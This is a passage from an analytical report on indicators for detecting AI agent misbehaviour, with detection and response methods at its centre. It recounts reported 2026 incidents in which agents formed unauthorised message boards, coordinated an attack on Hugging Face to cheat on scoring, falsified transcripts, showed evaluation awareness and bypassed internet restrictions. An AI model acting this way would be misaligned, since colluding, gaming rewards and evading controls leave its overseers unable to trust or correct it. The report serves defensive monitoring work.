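OpenAI and AISI both let agents with reduced safeguards reach the live internet without an alarm designed to catch misbehaviour as it happened. Each of these three conditions can be reasonable alone, but together they indicate weak controls. Before starting a test, an organisation can count how many planned runs combine all three, and add a live alarm or remove internet access until the count is zero.

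AISI discovered its problem in three days and OpenAI in 54, but this does not prove that AISI had better controls. AISI had only 122 runs to watch, while OpenAI had billions to search, and AISI's agents were detected through Tor traffic, which was unusual enough to stand out.

The warning signs would seem weaker to someone who did not know that a break-in followed. Many organisations have old portals and inboxes that staff check once a day, and most of these organisations have probably never had an agent break in. In MITRE's terms, these signs are still case-study behaviours.

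Some of the seven measurements might not have changed. The AWS role might have looked well used if its operator relied on most of its permissions every day. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a missing owner contributed to any of the incidents, though ownership is probably the easiest of the seven for a company to report.

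## Indicators of cascades among many agents, people and organisations

In a cascade, an error or harmful act by one agent, person or organisation triggers further errors or harmful acts by others. An organisation that monitors each of its agents closely can still miss harm that develops between them. OpenAI describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. About 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

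### Four mechanisms and their traces

Many actors can go wrong together for four different reasons, which leave different traces.

| Mechanism | What happens | Observables that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Error passed down a chain | One actor's wrong output becomes another's input | The same mistake in successive outputs; records of which output each actor used |
| Copied behaviour | An actor sees another's harmful act or instructions and does the same | The actor reads about the behaviour before adopting it; actors that have not read about it behave normally |
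| Shared model or supplier | One fault affects everyone who uses the same product | Failures start together, follow the product version, and occur in actors that have no contact |
| Divided task | Someone splits a harmful job into parts that each look harmless | The parts share a requester, a target or a destination, and their results fit together |

A fault in a shared product can affect many actors without any of them triggering another, so it is not strictly a cascade. An analyst still has to consider it because a count of affected actors can look the same in both cases.

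Suppose 12 agents at a delivery company tell customers the wrong date one morning because they read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. If all 12 take their dates from one scheduling agent, the error probably came from that agent, and correcting its output should correct the rest. If one agent saved a note about American date formats in a shared memory, and the others read it before they began misreading dates, they copied the behaviour. If the 12 agents have no contact but all received a new model overnight, the model is the more likely cause, especially if agents on the old version still get the dates right.

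When several agents do the same thing, it is hard to tell whether they copied each other, because agents running on the same model may have the same idea independently. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an example in its account of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). After the agents' message board became crowded, one agent set up a personal mailbox on it, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent set up a mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. Later still, an agent inspected an existing mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own. Only this last agent clearly copied the idea. METR could tell because it had records of what the agents read as well as what they did, and an organisation that wants to detect copying needs both.

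In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. The operators split the work into small technical requests and told the model that it was helping with legitimate security testing. A filter that judges each request alone can easily miss such a campaign, because security professionals make similar requests every day.

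An analyst has to look at several requests together to detect a task that has been divided among them, but can't check every combination. A company whose agents receive 1,000 requests a day has about 500,000 pairs of requests and 166 million groups of three. It can make the number manageable by comparing only requests that share an account, a target or a destination for the results. A person who uses a separate account for each part of the task will evade a detector that groups requests by account alone.

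### Nodes, links and four indicators

An organisation can draw its actors as nodes and link two of them when one sends the other a message, delegates work to it or uses data it wrote. Each link needs a direction and a time, because an error cannot reach an actor that finished its work before the error occurred.

The network should include people. If an agent drafts a sales forecast, a manager pastes it into a budget, and another agent reads the budget, the two agents are connected only through the manager. A map of agent-to-agent messages would leave out this connection.

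Links through shared data are also easy to miss because the two actors may run at different times. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access that the earlier agents had obtained. Stopping the earlier agents would not have broken this link, because the files were still in storage.

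Once an organisation has a network, it can measure how the network changes. The indicators below are informed guesses, like most single-agent indicators.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What it may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New links | Pairs of actors in contact for the first time, per day | Agents have found an unapproved channel | A new project has begun |
| Unusual synchrony | Actors that do the same rare thing within a short period | A shared fault, or coordinated action | A scheduled job or a brief outage |
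| Concentration on one node | Share of messages, delegations or data that involves the busiest node | One actor's error or instructions could reach many others | The designers chose one agent as coordinator |
| Growth | Newly affected actors per day, as a share of those running | The problem is spreading | Staff have started to search more thoroughly |

The baseline for **new links** depends on whether the designers intended the agents to interact. Agents that work as a team form new links whenever their tasks change, so the organisation has to learn the normal rate. If the agents are meant to have no contact, the baseline is zero and one message between them justifies an investigation.

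A short calculation can show whether **synchrony** is unusual. Suppose each of a company's 200 agents has a 1% chance of a failed login on any day, so the company should expect two a day. If the failures were independent, 12 or more agents would fail on the same day only about once in a million days, so an analyst who sees 12 can be confident that the failures have a common cause. That cause may simply be an expired certificate on the login server.

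Concentration among suppliers matters as well as concentration of messages. If 160 of a company's 200 agents use the same model, a faulty update to that model can affect 80% of the company's agents overnight, even if they never communicate. The company can calculate this share before anything goes wrong, which makes it a leading indicator of how large a failure could be.

One event can set off several of these indicators. A supplier's outage may cause synchronised errors and a burst of new links as agents look for help, so an analyst should not treat the alarms as independent evidence.

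### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further actors to which each affected actor spreads a problem. It comes from the study of infectious disease and suits copied behaviour and errors passed down a chain, but not a fault in a shared product, where no actor passes the problem to another.

Suppose R is 0.8. The actor where the problem starts affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. If R is below 1, the steps shrink and the total is

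1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This total includes the actor where the problem started.

| R | Average number of affected actors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

Small changes in R matter more as it approaches 1. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.95 makes the average cascade four times as large. Lowering R can also have a large effect. If a company adds a check that stops a quarter of transmissions, an R of 0.95 falls to about 0.71, and the average cascade shrinks from 20 actors to about 3.5.

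When R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies. A cascade may still die out by chance, or it may keep growing until it runs out of actors or someone stops it.

The formula assumes that the cascade starts with one actor and that each newly affected actor affects R others on average, regardless of which actor it is or when it is affected. It also assumes that there are always enough unaffected actors left, that no two actors pass the problem to the same actor, and that nobody intervenes.

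These assumptions fail in finite networks, since a company with 17 agents can't have 20 affected ones. Clustering can also limit a cascade. In a close-knit team, an error may reach every member quickly, but most later messages then go to agents that already have it. The cascade stops there unless a member has links outside the team.

An average can also hide a few highly connected actors. Suppose 1 agent in 20 passes a problem to 16 others and the rest pass it to nobody. Each agent then passes the problem to an average of 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 others (R = 0.8), so the average cascade affects five agents. But 19 cascades in 20 stop at the agent where they start, and the remaining one affects 81 agents on average. A company with this network has about a 60% chance of seeing ten incidents in a row stop at the first agent, and could easily conclude that its agents don't affect each other.

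Dividing the number of transmissions in a finished cascade by the number of agents it reached always gives an R below 1, however fast the cascade grew at first. For example, a cascade that started with one agent and reached 700 in total had 699 transmissions, which gives an R just below 1. An analyst should instead count how many others the early cases affected, and leave out recent cases that have not had time to affect anyone.

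### A simulation of 17 agents

In *Recursive Governance* (July 2026), Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated how a failure would affect 17 agents at a financial institution, including one that executes trades and another that makes credit decisions. The simulation has 15 links, each representing one agent's use of another's output. It used synthetic data and no language model.

Narayanan and Nagaraj forced the trading agent to fail a behavioural test. Their rule blocks every agent that depends on a failed one, directly or through others. It blocked six agents, and the other ten kept working. They acknowledge that this result follows from the rule's definition, which specifies the blocked agents as those that the failed agent's output can reach. The result shows that the software follows the rule, but doesn't measure how often a real agent would pass on an error.

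The network still shows how far a failure could reach. Its published links show that the trading agent was the worst one to fail. A failure in any of the other three top-level agents would have blocked three or four agents, and seven of the 17 agents have no dependents.

It also shows that the formula for R can be badly wrong in a small network. The 17 agents have an average of 15 ÷ 17 = 0.88 outgoing links. If every link passed on a failure, R would appear to be 0.88 and the formula would predict 8.5 affected agents. Starting a failure at each agent in turn and following the links gives an average of about 2.5 affected agents. The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that agents at the end of a chain have as many onward links as those at the start, whereas every chain in this network ends within three steps.

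Some of the six blocked agents may be working correctly. If each link passed on the trading agent's error half the time, only about 1.9 of the six would have it on average. Blocking all six as a precaution may be worthwhile when the agents move money, but it stops about four working agents to contain two faulty ones. A company could replace the assumed 50% with a measurement by planting a known error in an isolated copy of its system and counting the agents that repeat it.

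Narayanan and Nagaraj also simulated a monitor that compares the wording of an agent's reasoning with an approved baseline. It flagged the failed agent and the six blocked ones, but none of the other ten. The researchers had themselves altered the data for all seven flagged agents, so this result is not evidence that the failure changed the six agents' reasoning.

Another of their results applies to baselines generally. When the researchers set the alarm level by comparing two 250-sample halves of a baseline, the monitor wrongly flagged about 90% of healthy top-level agents. This happened because live monitoring used only the latest 100 samples, and smaller samples vary more. Matching the sample sizes when setting the alarm level removed the problem.

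### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal repository, and some discovered that they could leave messages there.

METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI's software scored the exercises, so that they could cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority used the board.

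All four mechanisms had a part in the incident:

- About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and many faced the same problem. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 22% of the exercises, but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.
- Agents copied one another. After one of them confirmed a way to read data on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.
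- An error also spread. The agents believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and one passed this belief to its successor in a set of notes. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so a large part of the agents' work addressed an obstacle that did not exist.
- Coordinating agents divided the attack into parts and assigned them to others.

Addressing only one mechanism would have left the others in place. For example, removing the impossible exercises would probably have led fewer agents to look for help, but it would not have closed the channel.

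### Warning signs before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of contact between its agents about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Group pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note asking for a missing file, and other agents begin to find and write such notes | New links between agents that should have none |
| By 26 May | Agents use information from the notes to reach the internet; an internal team observes some of the activity | Methods pass from one agent to another |
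| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Links on a shared service |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic puts the repository out of action; responders find that agents had gained administrator control | A surge in activity around one node |
| 8 July | One day after tests resume, agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt repository | Links return after an intervention |
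| 11 July | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's servers | The harm spreads to another organisation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did act on part of the problem in early July, when it took the repository offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know that the board existed or recognise the importance of the messages. The responders who investigated the June alert had known about the board. A map of the agents alone would not have revealed this gap in communication between people.

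The return of the message board on 8 July was probably the clearest warning. After losing their old channel, the agents quickly made another by a different method, which is a group-level form of persistence after refusal. The first messages on the new board came about two and a half days before the agents obtained data from Hugging Face, so there was time to intervene.

A count of messages alone could still have been misleading. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while more serious communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An indicator for new links should therefore record what passes along each link as well as the number of links.

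Growth in participation was also hard to interpret. In the first three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents posted. Another 23 joined in the next three hours, bringing the total to 76, and this slowdown could have looked like the end of the growth. The total later reached about 1,200, partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Dividing the number of participants by the number of agents running would have shown how much of the growth came from a larger share of agents joining and how much came from more agents running.

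Activity then fell on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. An analyst who saw only the falling number of messages might have attributed the drop to a security measure or to the agents losing interest.

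The concentration of assignments was visible early. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, when an equal share would have been 1% even if only 100 agents had been active. The coordinator's share fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became more active. A fall in the busiest agent's share can therefore mean that the group has become harder to stop, because it no longer depends on one agent.

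### What single-agent logs would have missed

Many of the messages would have looked like ordinary work in a server log. Agents wrote them by creating folders, which they could do with the permissions they needed to install software. A detector that checked each agent's permissions would have found nothing wrong with those actions.

Single-agent logs would also have made some agents seem to be malfunctioning, and an analyst might have discarded their runs. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing the exercise, because the results would help the others, and some crashed as a result.

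An instruction could originate several steps away from the agent that receives it. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine of the agents had received work traceable to the same coordinator, sometimes through other agents. One agent's log would usually include only the last step.

The individual records were still useful because agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding one another, so a person who read one of these transcripts could have discovered the board. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the reasoning was so explicit, but OpenAI already understood the incident when it made the claim, and it gave no false-alarm rate.

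The records may also have been less reliable than they looked. METR found that agents had falsified commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but the two accounts may refer to different records. The falsified entries are another reason to keep independent logs.

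METR's figures also have limits. Its two investigators and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a long time to notice. The counts are accurate enough to establish that the group was large and coordinated, but not to draw much from small differences between counts.

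### Who can see which data

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could see the whole attack from its own records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

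This kind of evidence falls into three tiers. Anyone can collect **open data**, such as public code, published incident reports and conversations users posted online. **Semi-open data** is available under conditions such as a fee or membership of an industry group. **Closed data** stays with the organisation that produced it, and includes a model's internal records and a customer's server logs.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that many of the most informative traces are not public, and that open sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They add that the cloud companies and model providers that can see the most are generally not looking for AI safety risks. Outsiders can see even less when an agent is moved from a cloud service to a company's own computers.

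| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| A client using an agent | Its own tasks, logs and losses | The same agent's behaviour at other clients |
| The agent's vendor | Errors and usage across clients, if contracts allow it | The harm inside each client's systems |
| The model provider | Requests to the model and its answers | What happened after an agent acted on an answer |
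| The cloud provider | Computing use, payments and network traffic | The purpose of the work |
| The target of an attack | The intrusion into its own systems | The agent's instructions and owner |
| An outside researcher | Open data, and some semi-open data | Almost everything else |

A vendor's fault can go unnoticed for a long time because each client sees only its own errors. Suppose a vendor's agent causes an average of one unexplained error a month at each of 300 clients, and a faulty update doubles the rate. A typical client now has two errors a month, but it would have had two or more in about a quarter of months at the old rate, so it has little reason to complain. If the vendor receives every report, it sees the monthly total rise from about 300 to about 600, whereas chance alone would rarely take it above 350.

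A shared product can also carry data from one client to another. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) list this "cross-customer contamination" in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* as one way personal data can leak. Their audit method includes tests for two other kinds of leak but none yet for this one. A client could hardly test for it alone, because it would need to know whether its data had appeared in someone else's results.

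### What sharing would require

OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually connected their evidence through a few details. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. An OpenAI server name and an outside storage account also appeared in both investigations.

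Organisations could make this kind of match faster if they agreed in advance on what to exchange. A useful report would contain the agent's vendor and model version, the time in a common time zone, and any accounts or server names involved. The two sides could compare hashes of credentials instead of sending the credentials themselves, provided the credentials are long and random enough that nobody could guess them from the hashes.

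Reports about vendor faults need less detail but more consistency. Clients have to use the same definition of an error and state how many tasks their agents completed. Without the task counts, a vendor that gains 100 clients will appear to have a worsening product. Each client could send weekly counts by model version without revealing customer records. Very small clients may still be identifiable from their counts, so the recipient should combine those counts before sharing the results.

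A vendor is the obvious recipient for reports of faults in its own product, but it has a commercial reason to play them down. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body with funding from outside the industry, formal data-sharing arrangements with infrastructure providers, and help from national AI safety institutes in getting access to closed data. This would address the conflict of interest, but it would also give one body a great deal of sensitive information, which would require strict limits on who can access the data and how long it is kept.

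Understanding a serious incident requires more than counts and account names. METR wants outside investigators to establish which models took part, whether different copies colluded and how their reasoning changed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the developer's records.

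The Hugging Face investigation partly achieved this, since OpenAI shared over a thousand transcripts and provided more data when the investigators asked. But OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR's remit did not include examining whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. Other organisations that want to know whether they were targets still depend on OpenAI to search its records and tell them.

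## Testing indicators and acting on them

Most of the indicators proposed for agents, reviewers, controls and groups are still informed guesses. An organisation can find out which ones work by fixing each indicator's definition, testing it on records of past incidents and ordinary activity, then running it on live data without acting on its alarms. The organisation also has to test its response to alarms, because an accurate alarm is of little use if nobody can stop the agent in time.

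### Fixing the definition first

A team that adjusts an indicator while looking at past incidents can make almost any pattern fit them. Suppose it has records of five incidents and tries 200 patterns that are unrelated to harm, each of which appears in 10% of all runs. A given pattern has only about a 0.9% chance of appearing in at least three of the five incidents, but the team should expect one or two of the 200 to do so. Purely by luck, such a pattern would seem to have a detection rate of at least 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

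The team should write the indicator's full specification, including the window and the alarm level, before it sees any test results. It should also keep some incidents out of the design process and test the finished indicator on them. If the team then lowers the alarm level to catch an incident that the indicator missed, that incident has become part of the design and can no longer serve as a test.

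A test must also be able to prove the definition wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives an example in its safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company. Its researchers first assumed that oversight designed for employees would work equally well on an AI coding agent, but withdrew the assumption because no measurement had any bearing on it. They replaced it with a claim about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks catch before the code enters the product, at a false-alarm rate that developers can work with. The new claim also specifies an opponent who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows the full review process. Nobody has gathered the evidence yet, but a test could refute the claim.

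### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the team runs the detector over old logs as if they were arriving live. If a log reached the security team two days late, the detector should also receive it two days late. The replay also needs ordinary activity from the same period so the team can measure false alarms.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related test. After a model designed to work for long periods took unwanted actions, OpenAI paused internal access to it. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time, and put the model back into a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misbehaviour they missed to be low-severity.

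The model chose its actions anew, so it did not always attempt the same thing the second time. Incidents like these had prompted the new safeguards, and OpenAI does not mention setting any aside for testing. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI reduced known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones. It does not include a false-alarm rate, although OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to interrupt people less.

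### Running the indicator silently

In a silent run, the detector works on live data and records its alarms, but the organisation doesn't yet use them to restrict agents. Existing blocks stay on, and reviewers still step in if they come across serious harm.

Suppose a company runs an indicator silently on 500 agents for eight weeks, or 4,000 agent-weeks, and it produces 80 alarms. The company now knows that its analysts would face about ten alarms a week, but it has learned much less about how well the indicator detects risk. If 1 agent-week in 1,000 is risky, the trial contains only about four risky agent-weeks, and nobody may notice the ones the indicator missed. Reading a random sample of 200 agent-weeks without alarms would probably not turn up any of them.

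Planted cases are a better way to measure detection. One proposal, from the RobotCorp case, is to plant harmful changes, each split across two to five code submissions. For each number of parts, testers would record how many changes the checks catch and how many submissions are made before they catch them.

A company can also check the detector against real cases from a separate source. According to the news summary *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor has reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents and identified all the incidents that staff had reported. This suggests that the monitor catches the kinds of incident people notice, but the comparison cannot show how many incidents both the staff and the monitor missed.

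### Measuring warning time

An indicator can have a high detection rate even when most of its alarms come too late. For example, it might fire in all five of the incidents that a company set aside for testing, but in most of them leave less than the four hours the company needs to respond.

| Incident | When the alarm came | Enough time to respond? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days before harm | Yes |
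| 2 | 20 hours before harm | Yes |
| 3 | 2 hours before harm | No |
| 4 | 10 minutes before harm | No |
| 5 | 1 hour after harm | No |

The detection rate is 100%, but the company could have acted in time in only 40% of the incidents. The average warning of almost 19 hours is misleading because one early alarm accounts for most of it. A test report should give the share of incidents in which the warning was longer than the response time, along with the detection and false-alarm rates.

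### Few cases, hindsight and uncertain labels

Five detections out of five are consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 48%. Bollinger and colleagues call their framework unvalidated because they had no confirmed incidents. They propose running autonomous agents in controlled environments to find out which behavioural signs work best.

The AISI tests and the attack on Hugging Face have since provided real cases, though fewer independent ones than there were agents. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack shared a message board, and nearly all ran on the same model. A team that designed an indicator on half of these agents' transcripts and tested it on the other half would be testing it on the incident it came from. The team should instead set aside whole incidents for testing.

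Public reports provide a larger collection of incidents. Bollinger and colleagues note that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, has documented hundreds from conversations that people shared online. But someone has to notice the behaviour, understand it and decide to report it, so the collection will contain too many obvious failures and too few subtle ones.

Labels are uncertain even when the facts are clear. One action that OpenAI's new safeguards missed was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI classed it as low-severity. A reviewer who judges actions by their outcome would agree, but one who judges them by what they could have done might not. Reviewers need a written rule for such cases, and they should apply it without knowing whether the indicator fired.

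The company should also report the cases it can't decide. If reviewers call 4 of the 80 alarms true, 64 false and 12 undecided, the share of true alarms could be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack. It points out that models had probed their surroundings and communicated with each other increasingly often during training. But in the training run that OpenAI reviewed, only the more serious kinds of message increased, and an analyst who had decided beforehand to count all messages would have seen no trend. To test the commentary's claim fairly, an analyst would need to choose the measure first, then check how many harmless training runs showed the same rise.

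### Signatures and anomaly detection

A signature is a rule that a person writes to match a known pattern. General anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Signatures have worked better in practice, and an AI security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that years of work on anomaly detection "never really succeeded". An AI safety researcher they interviewed still considered it the best available method for threats that nobody has seen before.

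An organisation can use both signatures and anomaly detection if it responds to them differently. A well-tested signature rarely fires on harmless activity, so it can block an action immediately. An anomaly is much more likely to be harmless, so it should normally go to a reviewer. When a reviewer finds that an anomaly was harmful, the team can write a signature for it and test the signature on ordinary activity.

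The Tor alert that exposed AISI's problem in July is a point in favour of signatures, because Tor traffic is a specific, recognisable trace. But a list of signatures written before July would probably not have included agents leaving each other messages in a software repository.

Both methods depend on someone collecting the right data. Another interviewee warned that an AI system might pursue a goal so unfamiliar that defenders would never think to look for its effects.

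### How indicators lose validity

An indicator that passes its tests can later stop working, sometimes because people or agents start to optimise for it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations. If a developer rewards an agent for keeping an indicator low, the agent may learn to avoid the harmful behaviour or only to set off fewer alarms, and the indicator would fall in either case. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of alarms can improve the figure by raising the threshold for an alarm.

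Developers should keep some indicators out of training and use them only for checking. Training on known failures can still help. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests based on real incidents also made its behaviour safer in actual use, but it could establish this only because it measured behaviour in use separately.

**Evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make test results unrepresentative. In one experimental training run in 2025, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. That increase does not prove that the model behaved differently in the tests it recognised. But suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If its awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, the share of tests in which testers saw misbehaviour would fall from 9.8% to 7.9%, and they might conclude that the model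 had improved.

The RobotCorp case lists evaluation awareness as an unresolved objection to any argument that the agent is incapable of scheming. The objection doesn't apply to the parts of the case that rely on controls, because checking every piece of code doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in earlier tests. Organisations should give more weight to evidence from real work, where available, than to test results, and should make their tests resemble that work.

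A data source can also become less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said its model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning a person or program reading it can tell less about what the model is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans, so a detector tuned on their transcripts may do worse on newer models.

A team can measure how much a detector relies on an agent's written reasoning by testing it on the same planted cases with and without that reasoning. If it catches 45 of 50 cases with the reasoning but only 20 without, the team should add other evidence before the reasoning becomes less useful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that also examines the model's tool use and internal activity. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work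 it monitors, so a smaller company may have to limit such monitoring to its riskiest agents.

Other sources change for more ordinary reasons. The security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that people increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public projects because they don't trust its quality enough to put their names on it. Public code will therefore reveal less about what agents are doing. Developers now connect to AI providers so routinely that the volume of this traffic alone is no longer a reliable indicator.

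An organisation should repeat the planted tests on a fixed schedule, as well as whenever a new model or tool ends the baseline.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The response to an alarm should depend on how confident the organisation is, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it.

| Response | Confidence that something is wrong | Possible harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
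| Record | Low | Small and easy to undo | An agent reads slightly more files than usual |
| Review | Low to moderate | Moderate, or not yet clear | An agent's report omits two deletions |
| Narrow permissions | Moderate, or low if the harm would be hard to undo | Serious but avoidable by removing some access | An agent keeps requesting credentials that its tasks don't need |
| Suspend | High, or moderate if severe harm may be under way | Severe or irreversible | An agent switches off an audit log without authorisation |
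| Investigate | Any level that leaves a serious alarm unexplained | Serious, or likely to affect other agents | An agent contacts an outside server and nobody knows why |

These responses can overlap. An investigation will often begin while the agent is suspended, and it should start by preserving the logs and a copy of the agent's memory.

The cost of undoing the response matters too. If narrowing an agent's permissions for a day costs $800 in delayed work and would prevent a $20,000 loss, the cost rule used earlier for alarm levels justifies narrowing them when the chance of danger is above 3.8%. A single alarm that indicates a 4.3% chance is therefore enough to narrow permissions, whereas a shutdown costing $20,000 would require a 50% chance.

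Someone also has to decide what to do when the evidence remains unclear. The session monitor OpenAI described in July can pause the agent and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm appears to be false. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The August rule is better for severe harm because it doesn't leave the decision to a user who wants the work finished, but applying it to every minor anomaly would stop a great deal of legitimate work.

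Suspending an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The RobotCorp case therefore adds a quarantine, in which the company withdraws all the code the agent has contributed since the last verified version and checks it again. The quarantine doesn't affect robots already sold, so a confirmed case of scheming would also trigger an audit of released products and, if necessary, a recall.

### Why a weekly indicator can't stop a ten-minute act

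If a harmful act takes ten minutes and starts at a random time, a weekly check has about a 0.1% chance of happening during it (10 of the week's 10,080 minutes). More frequent checks help, but only up to a point.

| Time between checks | Average wait for the next check | Chance that a check happens during the act |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 0.1% |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.7% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 17% |
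| One minute | 30 seconds | 100% |

Even a check every minute won't prevent the harm if a person then needs half an hour to respond. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity, and its teams then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false positive. An agent could complete six ten-minute acts in that hour, even though an hour is fast for a human investigation.

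When harm happens this fast, the organisation needs to block the action before the agent takes it. RobotCorp holds all of the agent's code until it passes the checks, so a slow check delays the code instead of letting it through. A company can do the same with deletions of live data, payments above a limit and changes to audit logs.

Weekly indicators still help a company decide what to block. If an agent's access has grown for a month without a good reason, the company can remove the excess permissions before the agent uses them.

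### Disqualifying indicators

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to define in advance which behaviours would disqualify an AI model from authorised access. If one were detected, the system would be promptly contained, lose its authority and undergo a formal review. They compare this with the common guidelines officials use to decide whether a person may see classified information.

Once an agent is doing valuable work, its managers have a reason to explain away a bad sign, and a rule written in advance makes that harder. The memorandum doesn't list the disqualifying behaviours. Disabling a monitor without authorisation and falsifying an audit record would be good candidates, because they have few innocent explanations.

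Even a very accurate rule will sometimes be wrong. If a company runs 500 agents and the rule raises one false alarm per 10,000 agent-weeks, the rule will wrongly flag an agent two or three times a year. Automatic containment is reasonable at that rate, but permanent disqualification should wait for the formal review.

Reviewers also have to decide what to disqualify. A security clearance belongs to one person, while a company may run hundreds of copies of one model. If the fault is in the model, removing a single copy leaves the others running with the same fault. But banning the model everywhere would not remove a malicious document that caused the behaviour.

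A supplier may replace a disqualified model with a slightly different version, which raises the question of when to readmit it. RobotCorp's case offers a workable rule. Its safety claim covers one combination of model version, supporting software and permissions, and changing any of these requires new tests. Until the agent passes them, it can propose code but can't add it to the product.

### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

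On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The direct harm appears to have been slight. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an alert went off and a person acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

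Monitoring therefore worked better than the response. The RobotCorp case proposes a drill for this kind of failure, in which the company triggers a real alarm and times how long the agent takes to stop. This drill could have revealed both the broken automatic stop and the confusion among staff.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was a broad response to one event, but it was reasonable because the event disproved the safety case's assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. If other runs relied on the same restrictions, stopping one agent would have left them exposed. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

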